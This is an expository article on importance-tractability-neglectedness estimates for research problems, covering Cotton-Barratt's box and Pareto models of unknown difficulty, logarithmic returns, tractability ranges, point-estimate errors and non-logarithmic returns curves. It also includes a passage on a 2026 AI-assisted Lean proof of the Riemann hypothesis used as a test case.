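# Importance, neglectedness and tractability estimates for research problems, and where they break down

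## What the three factors are and why they multiply

Funders, career advisers and researchers compare problems by multiplying their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is one divided by the money or labour already devoted to the problem. The product, called the three-factor estimate (often shortened to ITN), estimates the good that one more dollar or worker would do.

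### From a checklist to a formula

The method began as a set of questions, without any arithmetic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for outstanding giving opportunities and publishes its analysis. Its exploratory arm, GiveWell Labs, later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection* (2012), Karnofsky guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from their choice of cause, the step they seemed to think about least. GiveWell (2013) then made the cause its unit of analysis and looked for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance and tractability. That August, Muehlhauser (2013), in *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, recorded that GiveWell Labs was looking for "important, tractable, non-crowded causes".

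These judgements were coarse. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Karnofsky thought GiveWell could distinguish enormously important policy areas from reasonably important ones and from unimportant ones, but could say little with confidence beyond that. The criteria also overlapped. Gaps in existing efforts make a cause less crowded, and they also give reason to hope that a newcomer can make progress, which is tractability.

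The formula came from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) values research on a question when nobody knows how hard it is, and gives the result as kB/z. B is the benefit of having the answer a year earlier, z is everything spent on the question so far, and k is a constant that reflects how likely a solution is within reach. B, 1/z and k correspond to importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not intended the match and took it as some evidence that the informal method was robust. It is fairly weak evidence, because the model includes 1/z from the start by assuming that the chance of success from an extra dollar is k/z.

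The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours turned the factors into a scoring system in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published in April 2016. Tractability was a qualitative score at first. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) redefined it as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, and the scores multiplied properly only after that change.

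Funders still use the criteria, though not always as a strict product. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes them as proxies for cost-effectiveness. It gives much more weight to importance than a decade earlier and somewhat less to tractability, which staff found hard to judge over the medium term. In a strict product, every factor has equal weight, since a tenfold advantage in one offsets a tenfold disadvantage in any other. Giving tractability less weight makes sense if estimates of it are noisy, because an evaluator should pull noisy estimates towards the average.

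### The identity

Suppose R is the total resources that have gone into a problem, and U(R) is the total good they have done. A graph of U(R) against R is the problem's returns curve. Its slope at the present level of spending, U'(R), is the marginal value, meaning the good done by the next unit of resources. This can be very different from the average over all units so far. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave the example of mass vaccination in poor countries, which was extremely cost-effective until the Gates Foundation funded much of it. The average dollar spent on vaccines did a great deal of good, but the next one has to be spent on something harder to do.

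When the outcome is uncertain, U stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain.

Now let U_total be the good that a complete solution would do. Multiplying and dividing the slope by both U_total and R gives

U'(R) = U_total × [R·U'(R) / U_total] × [1/R]

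The left side is the marginal value. On the right, U_total is importance and 1/R is neglectedness. The bracket in the middle is tractability: it equals the share of the problem solved, divided by the proportional increase in resources that solved it. The units run

good done / whole problem × share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources × proportional increase in resources / dollar

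and everything cancels except good done per dollar.

Suppose a field has received $50 million, and solving its problem would add a million years of healthy life. Increasing funding by 1%, or $500,000, would solve 0.1% of the problem and add 1,000 healthy years. Tractability is 0.1% divided by 1%, or 0.1. Multiplying the three factors gives 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 1/50,000,000 = 0.002 healthy years per dollar, or $500 per healthy year. Dividing $500,000 by 1,000 years gives the same answer more simply.

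Cotton-Barratt calls the factorisation "mathematically trivial" but defends it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Few people have an intuition about what $1,000 would achieve in fusion research, for example, but they may have one about what working fusion would be worth. They can also look up what the field spends, and at least argue about what doubling that would achieve. The three factors are unnecessary where good per dollar can be measured directly, as it roughly can for insecticide-treated bed nets. 80,000 Hours recommends ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis when the data exist, and offers the three factors for cases where they don't, including original research.

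### The 80,000 Hours scores

Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of two points means a factor of ten. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so an evaluator adds the scores. The organisation calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Its yardsticks for scale include economic output and the risk of human extinction, and it uses its own judgement to convert between them. The table shows the yardstick for health.

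| Score | Scale: healthy life years gained per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Neglectedness: annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 billion | | | |
| 12 | 100 million | | 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less |
| 10 | 10 million | | 10 | $1 million |
| 8 | 1 million | 100% | 100 | $10 million |
| 6 | 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 | $100 million |
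| 4 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 0 | 100 | 0.01% | 1 million | $100 billion |

A problem about the size of cancer scores 12 on scale. If it also scores 6 on solvability and 6 on neglectedness, its total is 24. With these scores, a solution is worth 100 million healthy life years annually, and doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem, which is worth 10 million. A thousand people already work on it, so doubling the effort would take a thousand more. Each new person would account for a thousandth of the gain, or 10,000 healthy life years, which is the figure 80,000 Hours gives for a total of 24.

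80,000 Hours warns against relying on such figures. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart, which is a factor of 100 or more. It treats a gap of three points (a factor of about 32) or fewer as a close call. Some scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but the organisation does not believe that real differences are so large.

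Small inconsistencies matter on a scale like this. The guide's text gives a problem with $10 billion of annual spending a score of 4, but its table gives 2, a tenfold discrepancy. The guide also defines solvability in one place as a share of the remaining problem and in another as a share of the problem whose scale the evaluator has scored. These definitions agree for an almost untouched problem but differ by a factor of ten for one that is nine-tenths solved. The product is right only if importance and solvability cover the same portion of the problem.

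Definitions of resources also differ. 80,000 Hours counts a year's spending, whereas the z in Cotton-Barratt's kB/z is all spending to date. If a field's budget has grown by 10% a year for a long time, the total to date is about eleven times the current year's figure. Either measure works if tractability refers to a proportional increase in the same measure, but mixing them makes the answer wrong by a factor of about eleven in this example.

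Neglectedness also depends on whose effort we count. Little money goes directly to research on the causes of ageing, but much of biomedicine contributes to it by accident. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort and adjusts solvability to account for accidental effort, reasoning that doubling a small deliberate effort will not solve much if a large accidental one has already tried the promising approaches. This adjustment is sound in principle but easy to forget.

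### Does neglectedness assume diminishing returns?

Critics often object that the estimate favours small fields by construction, because dividing by R seems to assume that each dollar does less than the one before. That assumption may not hold if a project has high set-up costs, produces results only near its end, or gets cheaper per unit as it grows.

This is mistaken as a complaint about the formula. The product is an identity for any returns curve that has a slope, because R and U_total each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* raised a good test case, a drug that will cost a known $1 billion to create. Assume for simplicity that partial progress has value in proportion to the money spent, so each dollar delivers one billionth of the benefit. After $10 million, doubling spending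 would add 1% of the benefit, and tractability times neglectedness is 0.01/10,000,000, or one billionth per dollar. After $100 million, doubling spending would add 10%, and the product is 0.1/100,000,000, also one billionth. Neglectedness has fallen tenfold and tractability has risen tenfold, so the marginal value is unchanged.

The arithmetic is right, but MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, point out that it is odd to call a problem more tractable merely because more people work on it, and that a high 1/R is a reason for extra work only when returns diminish. They propose a different split. One factor is the average ease of the whole problem, meaning the full solution divided by the total work it requires. The other, leverage, is the ease of progress now relative to that average. The drug has a leverage of exactly one throughout.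 A field whose easy discoveries have yet to be made has a leverage above one, whatever its size. This split requires the evaluator to estimate the total work needed for the solution, which is usually unknown in research.

So the objection fails against the formula, but it does apply to how people use it, because anyone who fills in a factor without knowing the returns curve is making an assumption about returns. Suppose two fields have the same importance and identical returns curves, but one has 10 researchers and the other has 100. An evaluator with no particular view on tractability gives both the same tractability score, so the smaller field comes out ten times better. This is correct if the curves are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources brings the same progress. If the curves are straight lines, the next researcher does as much good in either field, and the tenfold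 advantage comes only from the evaluator's guess that the two are equally tractable.

### A doubling is not the next dollar

The identity defines tractability for a tiny proportional increase in resources, whereas the 80,000 Hours rubric defines it for a doubling. The difference matters little under logarithmic returns. If progress is a·ln(R), marginal tractability is a, while a doubling brings a·ln(2), or 0.69a. If doubling resources would solve 10% of a problem, its marginal tractability is therefore about 14%, and the extra person in the worked example is worth about 14,400 healthy life years rather than the 10,000 the rubric gives. That gap is about a third of a point on the 80,000 Hours scale, much less than the error in any of the three scores.

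The estimate is less reliable when the benefit arrives only at a threshold. Suppose that a problem needs exactly 1,500 person-years of work, that 1,000 have gone in, and that nobody benefits until the last one is done. Doubling the work would solve the whole problem, so solvability gets the top score of 8, and one extra person-year is valued at a thousandth of the entire benefit. If the work then stops, that person-year achieves nothing. A funder who can pay for the missing 500 should evaluate them together and ignore the estimate for a single year. The error is less serious when no one knows where the threshold lies, because each additional person-year then has some chance of crossing it, so expected value rises smoothly even though actual value jumps.

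### What is different about research

In research, the threshold is usually unknown. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt contrasts such problems with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well. For fusion power or a malaria vaccine, the plausible costs can range over a factor of ten or a hundred, and past spending is a poor guide to how much more is needed.

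Research problems also stay solved. A vaccine has to be invented only once, and anyone who can make it can then use it year after year, whereas a bed net programme protects the people who receive nets and has to keep handing them out. This tends to make the importance of research problems very large. It also means that an extra researcher often contributes an earlier answer, rather than one the world would otherwise have lacked.

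An evaluator also can't safely assume that importance and tractability vary independently across research questions. In the economic model in *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024), a question's novelty, roughly its distance from what people already know, determines both the value of the answer and the difficulty of finding it. The value rises with novelty only up to a point.

An estimate for research can therefore go wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The true difficulty may lie far outside the range the evaluator considered, or the returns to extra work may be low at the field's current level of investment and high further on. Someone else may be about to solve the problem, in which case extra work would bring the solution forward by only a few months. New money may cause other funders to leave or draw more of them in. A field may have few researchers because capable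 people looked at it and gave up. A result may be worth little until a separate line of research succeeds. An evaluator can raise a problem's score by defining the problem more narrowly around its promising part. Multiplying three best guesses gives the wrong expected value if the factors are correlated, as they are when a problem matters most in the cases where it is hardest to solve. And when someone ranks many problems using noisy estimates, the top problem probably ranks first partly because of the noise.

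## Problems of unknown difficulty and the case for logarithmic returns

An evaluator who gives two fields the same tractability score without studying their returns curves is in effect assuming logarithmic returns. Arguably, this assumption is often about right for research, because if nobody can say within a factor of ten how hard a problem is, each doubling of the resources spent on it has roughly the same chance of solving it.

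### The box model

Cotton-Barratt models each problem as having an unknown difficulty D. The problem is solved once spending reaches D, and spending less achieves nothing. The model ignores differences in how much teams achieve per dollar and the role of luck in discoveries, but Cotton-Barratt doubts that including them would change the results much. Splitting a problem into parts may not reveal D, because if one part contains nearly all the difficulty, finishing the others gives little idea of how much work is left.

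By Cotton-Barratt's rough test, a problem's difficulty D is unknown if there is no amount X for which D has more than a 30% chance of lying between X and 10X. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the cost by ten, beliefs this vague form a wide, smooth hump, which the box model replaces with a rectangle. The rectangle runs from x, the spending at which a solution first becomes plausible, to y, the spending by which the problem would surely be solved. D is equally likely to fall anywhere between x and y on the logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 billion and $10 billion, although the second interval is a hundred times longer in dollars.

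In natural logarithms, the rectangle is ln(y/x) wide. When total spending reaches z, it has covered ln(z/x) of that width, so

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve is the chance that the next dollar brings success:

marginal chance at z = 1 / (z · ln(y/x))

The first formula is a logarithmic returns curve. In the second, 1/z is neglectedness and the remaining factor, 1/ln(y/x), is tractability. An evaluator can therefore estimate tractability from two guesses about cost.

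Suppose the bounds are $10 million and $100 billion, a factor of 10,000 apart, so ln(y/x) is about 9.2. Once $100 million has been spent, the chance of success is 25%, and another $1 million adds about 0.11 percentage points. Once $1 billion has been spent, the chance is 50%, and another $1 million adds about a tenth as much. Doubling total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points in either case.

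Those are chances as they looked before work began. Most real problems have already absorbed money without yielding a solution. If a field has spent z and would have noticed success, D must be greater than z. The evaluator cuts off the part of the rectangle below z and rescales the rest, which gives

marginal chance after failing up to z = 1 / (z · ln(y/z))

After $100 million without success, the next $1 million has a 0.14% chance of success rather than 0.11%, because the same total probability now covers a narrower range. Doubling total spending from that point has a 10% chance. A doubling after $10 billion of failure has a 30% chance, and one after $50 billion is certain to succeed. These chances rise only because the estimate assumes an upper bound, y. If a field has spent half of y without success, an evaluator should probably start to doubt that y is high enough.

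### The Pareto version

Someone who can't put even rough bounds on a problem's difficulty might start from a power-law distribution, which has the same shape at every scale. After z dollars have been spent without success, the difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, and the chance that it exceeds some larger amount w is (z/w)^α. The next dollar then has about an α/z chance of solving the problem, while doubling the total spent has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance, however many doublings have already failed. If α is 0.15, the chance per doubling is about 10%.

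Cotton-Barratt took this model from Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who had used it in a working paper about general-purpose AI. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Mennen were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained, not when anyone would build such a system.

Ignorance of a problem's difficulty doesn't by itself determine α. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of solved problems, but this would make problems look too easy because it leaves out the unsolved ones.

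A Pareto distribution also implies that a solution could come at any minute, but an extra $100 will not give us fusion power today. Like the box model, it assumes that enough spending will eventually produce a solution, but some problems are impossible. An evaluator can correct for the assumption of an eventual solution by multiplying the prior chance of success by the probability that the problem is solvable. Failure then also lowers the probability that the problem is solvable. If that probability was 50% at the start and spending has covered half of the box without success, it falls to 33%.

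### From one problem to a whole field

For a single problem, logarithmic returns describe only expected progress, since actual progress comes in one jump. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field containing many different problems tends to show logarithmic returns in its actual results too, and calls this the law of logarithmic returns, though it is a law only in the loose sense that Moore's law is.

The argument needs three assumptions. First, the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly across several orders of magnitude. Second, the benefit of solving a problem is not strongly related to its difficulty. Third, the benefits are not so heavy-tailed that one discovery is worth far more than the next most valuable, because the field's returns curve would then jump, as a single problem's does.

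The result also depends on the order in which researchers tackle the problems. Suppose they know how hard each problem is but not what it is worth, and do the easiest first. A field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. The three groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion to finish. Since benefit is unrelated to difficulty, each group is worth about the same, so every tenfold increase in spending buys about the same progress.

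Researchers who know both the costs and the benefits would start with the problem that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost. If costs vary much more than benefits do, these ratios also range over several orders of magnitude, and the same reasoning applies. Researchers who know neither would divide their effort equally among all the problems at once. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expects their results to fall between these extremes.

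Cotton-Barratt tried the equal division in a spreadsheet with 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest takes 1 unit of work, and each later one takes 5% more than the one before. The hardest takes 125, and all 100 together take about 2,610. (Cotton-Barratt gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem.) A second version has 200 problems. The table shows how much the marginal value falls as the total work increases, alongside the fall expected under logarithmic returns.

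| Problems in the field | Total work rises from | Fall under logarithmic returns | Fall when researchers work on all problems at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 to 1,000 | 5 times | about 4 times |
| 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 times | about 1.4 times |
| 200 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 times | 1.9 times |

The middle row fits badly because the field is running out of problems. Researchers have solved 58 of the 100 after 1,000 units and 81 after 2,000, so they put more and more effort into each remaining problem. Cotton-Barratt suspects this is mostly an artefact, since work in a real field usually opens up new questions. A possible exception is the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end.

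The easiest-first rule fits the law much better on the same list. After R units of work, the next problem takes 1 + R/20 units, so once R is well above 20, each further unit solves about 20/R problems. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal value falls by a factor of 1.98.

The assumption that benefit is unrelated to difficulty seems the weakest of the three. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, a question's novelty affects both. If harder problems tend to be worth more, the later groups yield more benefit than the earlier ones, and returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns would. Returns diminish faster if the easiest breakthroughs are the most valuable, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is sometimes true.

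Logarithmic returns also imply that a field whose resources grow exponentially will make progress at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt uses this to estimate marginal value from a record of past progress. Suppose investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase then adds 0.6 months, so a doubling would add about 14 months. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had made the reverse inference in 1978, concluding that returns were logarithmic because first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Measured returns in particular fields are less uniform than this.

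### A hundredfold range of tractability

The 80,000 Hours scores for tractability span a factor of 10,000. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that if returns are roughly logarithmic, tractability varies much less than that among the problems people seriously analyse.

Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and problems that tractable are rarely also large and neglected. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are at least that tractable, so most should lie within a factor of ten of the baseline. If one problem is 300 times larger than another, a strong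 claim about tractability is needed to make up the difference.

A commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming the conclusion. Kwa replied that the assumption is that a single problem's tractability stays about the same as resources grow, whereas the conclusion compares different problems. But logarithmic returns alone don't set a lower limit on tractability, because each doubling of resources could produce the same tiny amount of progress. The lower limit comes from Kwa's judgement about what a thousand times the resources would achieve.

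The box model gives some support for that judgement. The prior chance from one doubling is about 30% divided by the number of factors of ten between the bounds:

| Ratio of upper to lower bound | Chance from one doubling |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 10 billion | 3% |

Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance requires the range of possible costs to span at least 3.3 factors of ten, which limits the chance that doubling the resources solves the problem to about 9%, close to Kwa's baseline. Lowering that chance to 1% by widening the range would take thirty factors of ten, and nobody is that uncertain about the cost of a research project. A very low tractability therefore has to come from something else, usually a high probability that the problem is impossible or would cost far more than any imaginable budget. If an evaluator thinks a problem is 99%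 likely to be impossible, its tractability falls a hundredfold, and the width of the range hardly matters.

Kwa's exceptions include teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid. Even if they allow it, physicists have no plan of attack, and a researcher would have to study some other part of physics, hoping it leads to a new theory. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because "we do not have an attack". The other exceptions are problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. Hauling away a pile of rubbish costs about the same per load throughout, so tractability rises with the effort already made, as it did for the billion-dollar drug. For linear problems like this, Kwa recommends dropping neglectedness and directly estimating what share of the problem another dollar would solve.

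Commenters also tested the lower limit with the example of a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success. One thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might find a trick. Another replied that a student who can't get hints or learn anything new may already have tried every available tool, which would make a chance below 1% reasonable. The first came to agree that this held for some kinds of problem, depending largely on whether the student could learn new material. Researchers can usually learn, because they develop methods and borrow them from other fields, so a chance above 1% seems the better default for a research field. That default is less convincing for a field that has stopped producing new methods.

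Problems with similar tractability can still be hard to solve, because even ten doublings of resources is a thousandfold increase. The range of tractability applies only to problems of ordinary breadth, since an evaluator can change a problem's tractability a lot by defining the problem more broadly or narrowly.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Kwa gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had occupied mathematicians for about 150 years, as one example of a very hard problem. Kwa thought that a thousand times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of solving it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities'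 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Waterloo mathematician Rubinstein, reports a separate check that also found no errors.

The Riemann hypothesis was a solvable problem, and its long history of failed attempts did not mean that a solution was far away. Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier attempt with Claude had not resolved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus still pointed to 2035 shortly before the announcement, but adds that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date.

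The proof is much weaker evidence about how tractable the hypothesis was. Suppose one person had given it a 10% chance of being proved under some fixed increase in resources, and another had given it 0.1%. If that increase happened and a proof followed, the odds should shift a hundredfold towards the first person's estimate. But nobody knows how large the increase was. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises press reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If all that number theory counts as effort on the problem, Claude's work may have increased the total by only a small percentage, and the hypothesis looks extremely tractable. If only direct attempts count, and we convert Claude's work into years of a mathematician's time, it may have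 doubled the total several times, and the hypothesis looks more ordinary. The box model also assumes that a unit of resources does the same amount of work throughout, but Claude was a new kind of worker.

A single success also cannot show whether the chance had been 15% or 90%, or how widely tractability varies among other problems. The example is still a fair test case, because Kwa chose it four years before the proof. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar point, that sceptics could dismiss earlier AI results by saying those famous problems happened to be easy for AI, but people had named this one in advance more often than any other.

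*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) provides a larger and more useful sample. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of the top 300 each year, and the rate hardly depended on a problem's rank. If mathematical effort grew by 4% a year (an illustrative figure), it doubled about every 18 years, and the chance of a solution per doubling was about 16%, close to Kwa's baseline. However, this is an average, and it would look the same if a few problems were easy and the rest were hopeless.

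In the six months before Binder wrote in December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100. Binder estimates that the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics took about 400,000 times as much computation as the one that took the least, though these estimates are highly uncertain. The difficulty of mathematical problems does seem to range over many orders of magnitude, as the box model and the law of logarithmic returns both require. The solved problems can't show how low tractability goes, because the least tractable problems are presumably among the 68 that remain.

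### All-or-nothing problems and point estimates

Many research problems produce value only when somebody solves them. Ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth little if nobody finds the last one. Fermat could not have known whether his last theorem would take six months or three centuries to prove. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Moorhouse, 2024) uses the box model to show how a single best guess of difficulty misleads people about such problems.

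The mistaken argument is roughly this. Solving the problem in time would be enormously valuable. Our best guess is that the world will narrowly fail to do so, and that a determined extra effort would be enough to succeed. Therefore nearly all the value of a solution depends on that effort.

Suppose the rest of the world will spend z₀ and the push would raise the total to z₁, both within the box. The push decides the outcome only if D lies between them, and the chance of that is

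ln(z₁/z₀) / ln(y/x)

The numerator depends on the size of the push, and the denominator is the width of the uncertainty. Suppose the best guess is that the problem will take $1 billion to solve. The world will spend $800 million without the push, which would bring the total to $1.2 billion. Someone who treats the guess as certain gives the push full credit for the solution. The next table keeps $1 billion as the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale and varies the bounds.

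| Plausible difficulty | Chance that the push decides the outcome |
|---|---|
| Exactly $1 billion | 100% |
| $500 million to $2 billion | 29% |
| $100 million to $10 billion | 9% |
| $10 million to $100 billion | 4% |

In the last row, the point estimate overstates the value of the push by a factor of about 23. When the push doesn't change the outcome, the problem is often easy enough for the world to solve anyway, and otherwise it is too hard even with the push. Moorhouse doubts that people often make the mistake this explicitly, but thinks that many overestimate the chance that they or their community will make the difference. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", accepting that one's effort will probably not decide the outcome while recognising that a small chance of doing so can still justify the effort.

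Greater uncertainty about difficulty lowers the three-factor estimate, because widening the box lowers the average tractability, which is 1/ln(y/x). Uncertainty about tractability is different. If the other two factors are known, the estimate depends only on the average tractability and not on the spread around it.

"Best guess" is ambiguous for a wide box because it could mean the median or the mean. The box from $10 million to $100 billion has a median of $1 billion but a mean of almost $11 billion, because the most expensive cases raise the mean. A Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less has no finite mean.

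Cotton-Barratt replied to Moorhouse that a point estimate can also understate the value of extra work, and Moorhouse agreed. If the best guess in the example were $5 billion, a total of $1.2 billion would fall far short, and the push would look worthless. But a box from $50 million to $500 billion, whose middle on a log scale is $5 billion, still gives the push a 4% chance. People who despair of a hard problem can therefore be making the same error as people who expect their work to solve it. Moorhouse's calculation assumes that the solution has to arrive by some deadline. Without a deadline, extra work may only make the solution arrive sooner.

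### Where the derivation fails

Even when a problem's total cost is unknown, it may be clear that some amounts are too small to solve it. When COVID-19 appeared, as a commenter on Kwa's post pointed out, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine for it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have given no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for delivering doses to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. Early money is sometimes valuable because it attracts later money, but in this case far more was obviously coming regardless of the first million.

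Cotton-Barratt describes the general case as a task with one predictable part and one part of unknown difficulty. Suppose the predictable part costs 1,000 units and the unknown part costs anywhere from 1 to 10,000, distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale. Doubling total spending from 500 to 1,000 then has no chance of finishing the task, but a further 10% increase, to 1,100, has a 50% chance. The evaluator should subtract the cost of the predictable part and apply the box model only to the rest.

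A known upper limit on difficulty causes a different distortion. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly work after 100,000 units of effort, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker way exists. All the probability that would have lain above 100,000 units is now concentrated at 100,000. Returns look logarithmic during the search for a shortcut, but the last few units of the slow method carry a large share of the total chance of success.

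For whole fields, the law is least reliable at the beginning and the end. As R approaches zero, 1/R grows without limit, so an almost untouched field gets an almost unlimited score. In the list of 100 problems, the approximation 20/R implies that after five units of work each further unit will solve four problems, but the true figure is 0.8. A new field may also have no organisations to fund. Another commenter on Kwa's post investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it after finding no organisation working on it.

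Young fields can also gain more from growth than the law predicts. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. On a square-root curve, each doubling brings about 1.4 times as much as the one before. A field with a fixed list of problems eventually runs out of them, as the spreadsheet field does after 2,610 units, whereas a logarithmic curve would keep rising.

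## Returns curves that are not logarithmic

Young fields seem to follow a square-root curve, and a field that needs an expensive instrument may produce nothing until it has one. The curve matters for rankings, because the bonus that a small field deserves depends on how fast returns diminish. A single number, η (the Greek letter eta), can express that speed:

marginal value = c · R^(−η)

Here R is the resources already spent, and c is how promising the field is apart from its funding. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1. When η is 0.5, total progress grows with the square root of R. When η is 0, the curve is a straight line and every dollar does as much good as the one before. A negative η means increasing returns, and an η above 1 means that progress levels off towards a ceiling.

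If two fields have the same c, the ratio of their marginal values is the ratio of their funding raised to the power η.

| η | Returns curve | Advantage of a field with 10 times less funding | Advantage of a field with 1,000 times less funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | levels off | 32 times | 32,000 times |
| 1 | logarithmic | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | square root | 3.2 times | 32 times |
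| 0 | straight line | none | none |
| −0.5 | increasing returns | 3.2 times worse | 32 times worse |

On the 80,000 Hours scale, a thousandfold difference in funding counts for six points of neglectedness. At η = 0.5 it should count for three, which is less than the four-point gap the organisation wants before it trusts a ranking. An evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the difference in neglectedness scores by η. Another way is to leave neglectedness alone and score the larger field as 32 times more tractable, as the identity requires at η = 0.5, but few evaluators would think to do this.

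### Laboratories, fields and the economy

Returns can diminish inside a laboratory, across a field, or over time in a whole economy, and people often cite evidence about one as if it applied to another. Myers (2023) argues in *The Economics of Science* that the unit of analysis, from one scientist to the entire research budget, determines which policy questions a finding can be used to answer.

Suppose a laboratory with n staff produces √n results a year. Ten laboratories of four people produce 20 results. Doubling the staff of each laboratory raises the total to about 28, but opening ten more laboratories of four raises it to 40. Returns diminish inside each laboratory, but the field has constant returns as long as new laboratories can open. If results become twice as hard to get over the next twenty years, the twenty laboratories will produce 20 a year instead of 40. Output per researcher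 will have halved, but an extra laboratory will still add as much as each existing one produces.

To compare two fields, an evaluator needs each field's current returns curve. This is the hardest of the three curves to measure, because nobody runs the same field twice with different budgets.

### Mature and young fields

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) presents evidence from nineteenth-century publication records that returns follow a square-root curve in young fields and a logarithmic curve in mature ones. The pattern was the same in mathematics and physics, even though only physics needs instruments.

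Even in the mature phases, the relation between total and first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly from period to period, so the slope over the next few years may differ greatly from the long-run slope. The result also depends on what the historian counts. For new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns. For the same discipline in the same century, an evaluator would therefore set η at 0 or below when counting theorems, but at 1 when counting first-rate mathematicians. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors measures progress well, but counting theorems is surely worse, since most theorems matter very little.

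Young fields get a smaller bonus if returns follow a square root at low spending and a logarithm after that. If the switch comes at $10 million, with no jump in marginal value there, a field that has received $1 million has 316 times the marginal value of an equally promising field that has received $1 billion. If returns were logarithmic throughout, the ratio would be 1,000.

### Research effort and economic growth

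In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of a measure of technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For the United States as a whole, the measure is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers.

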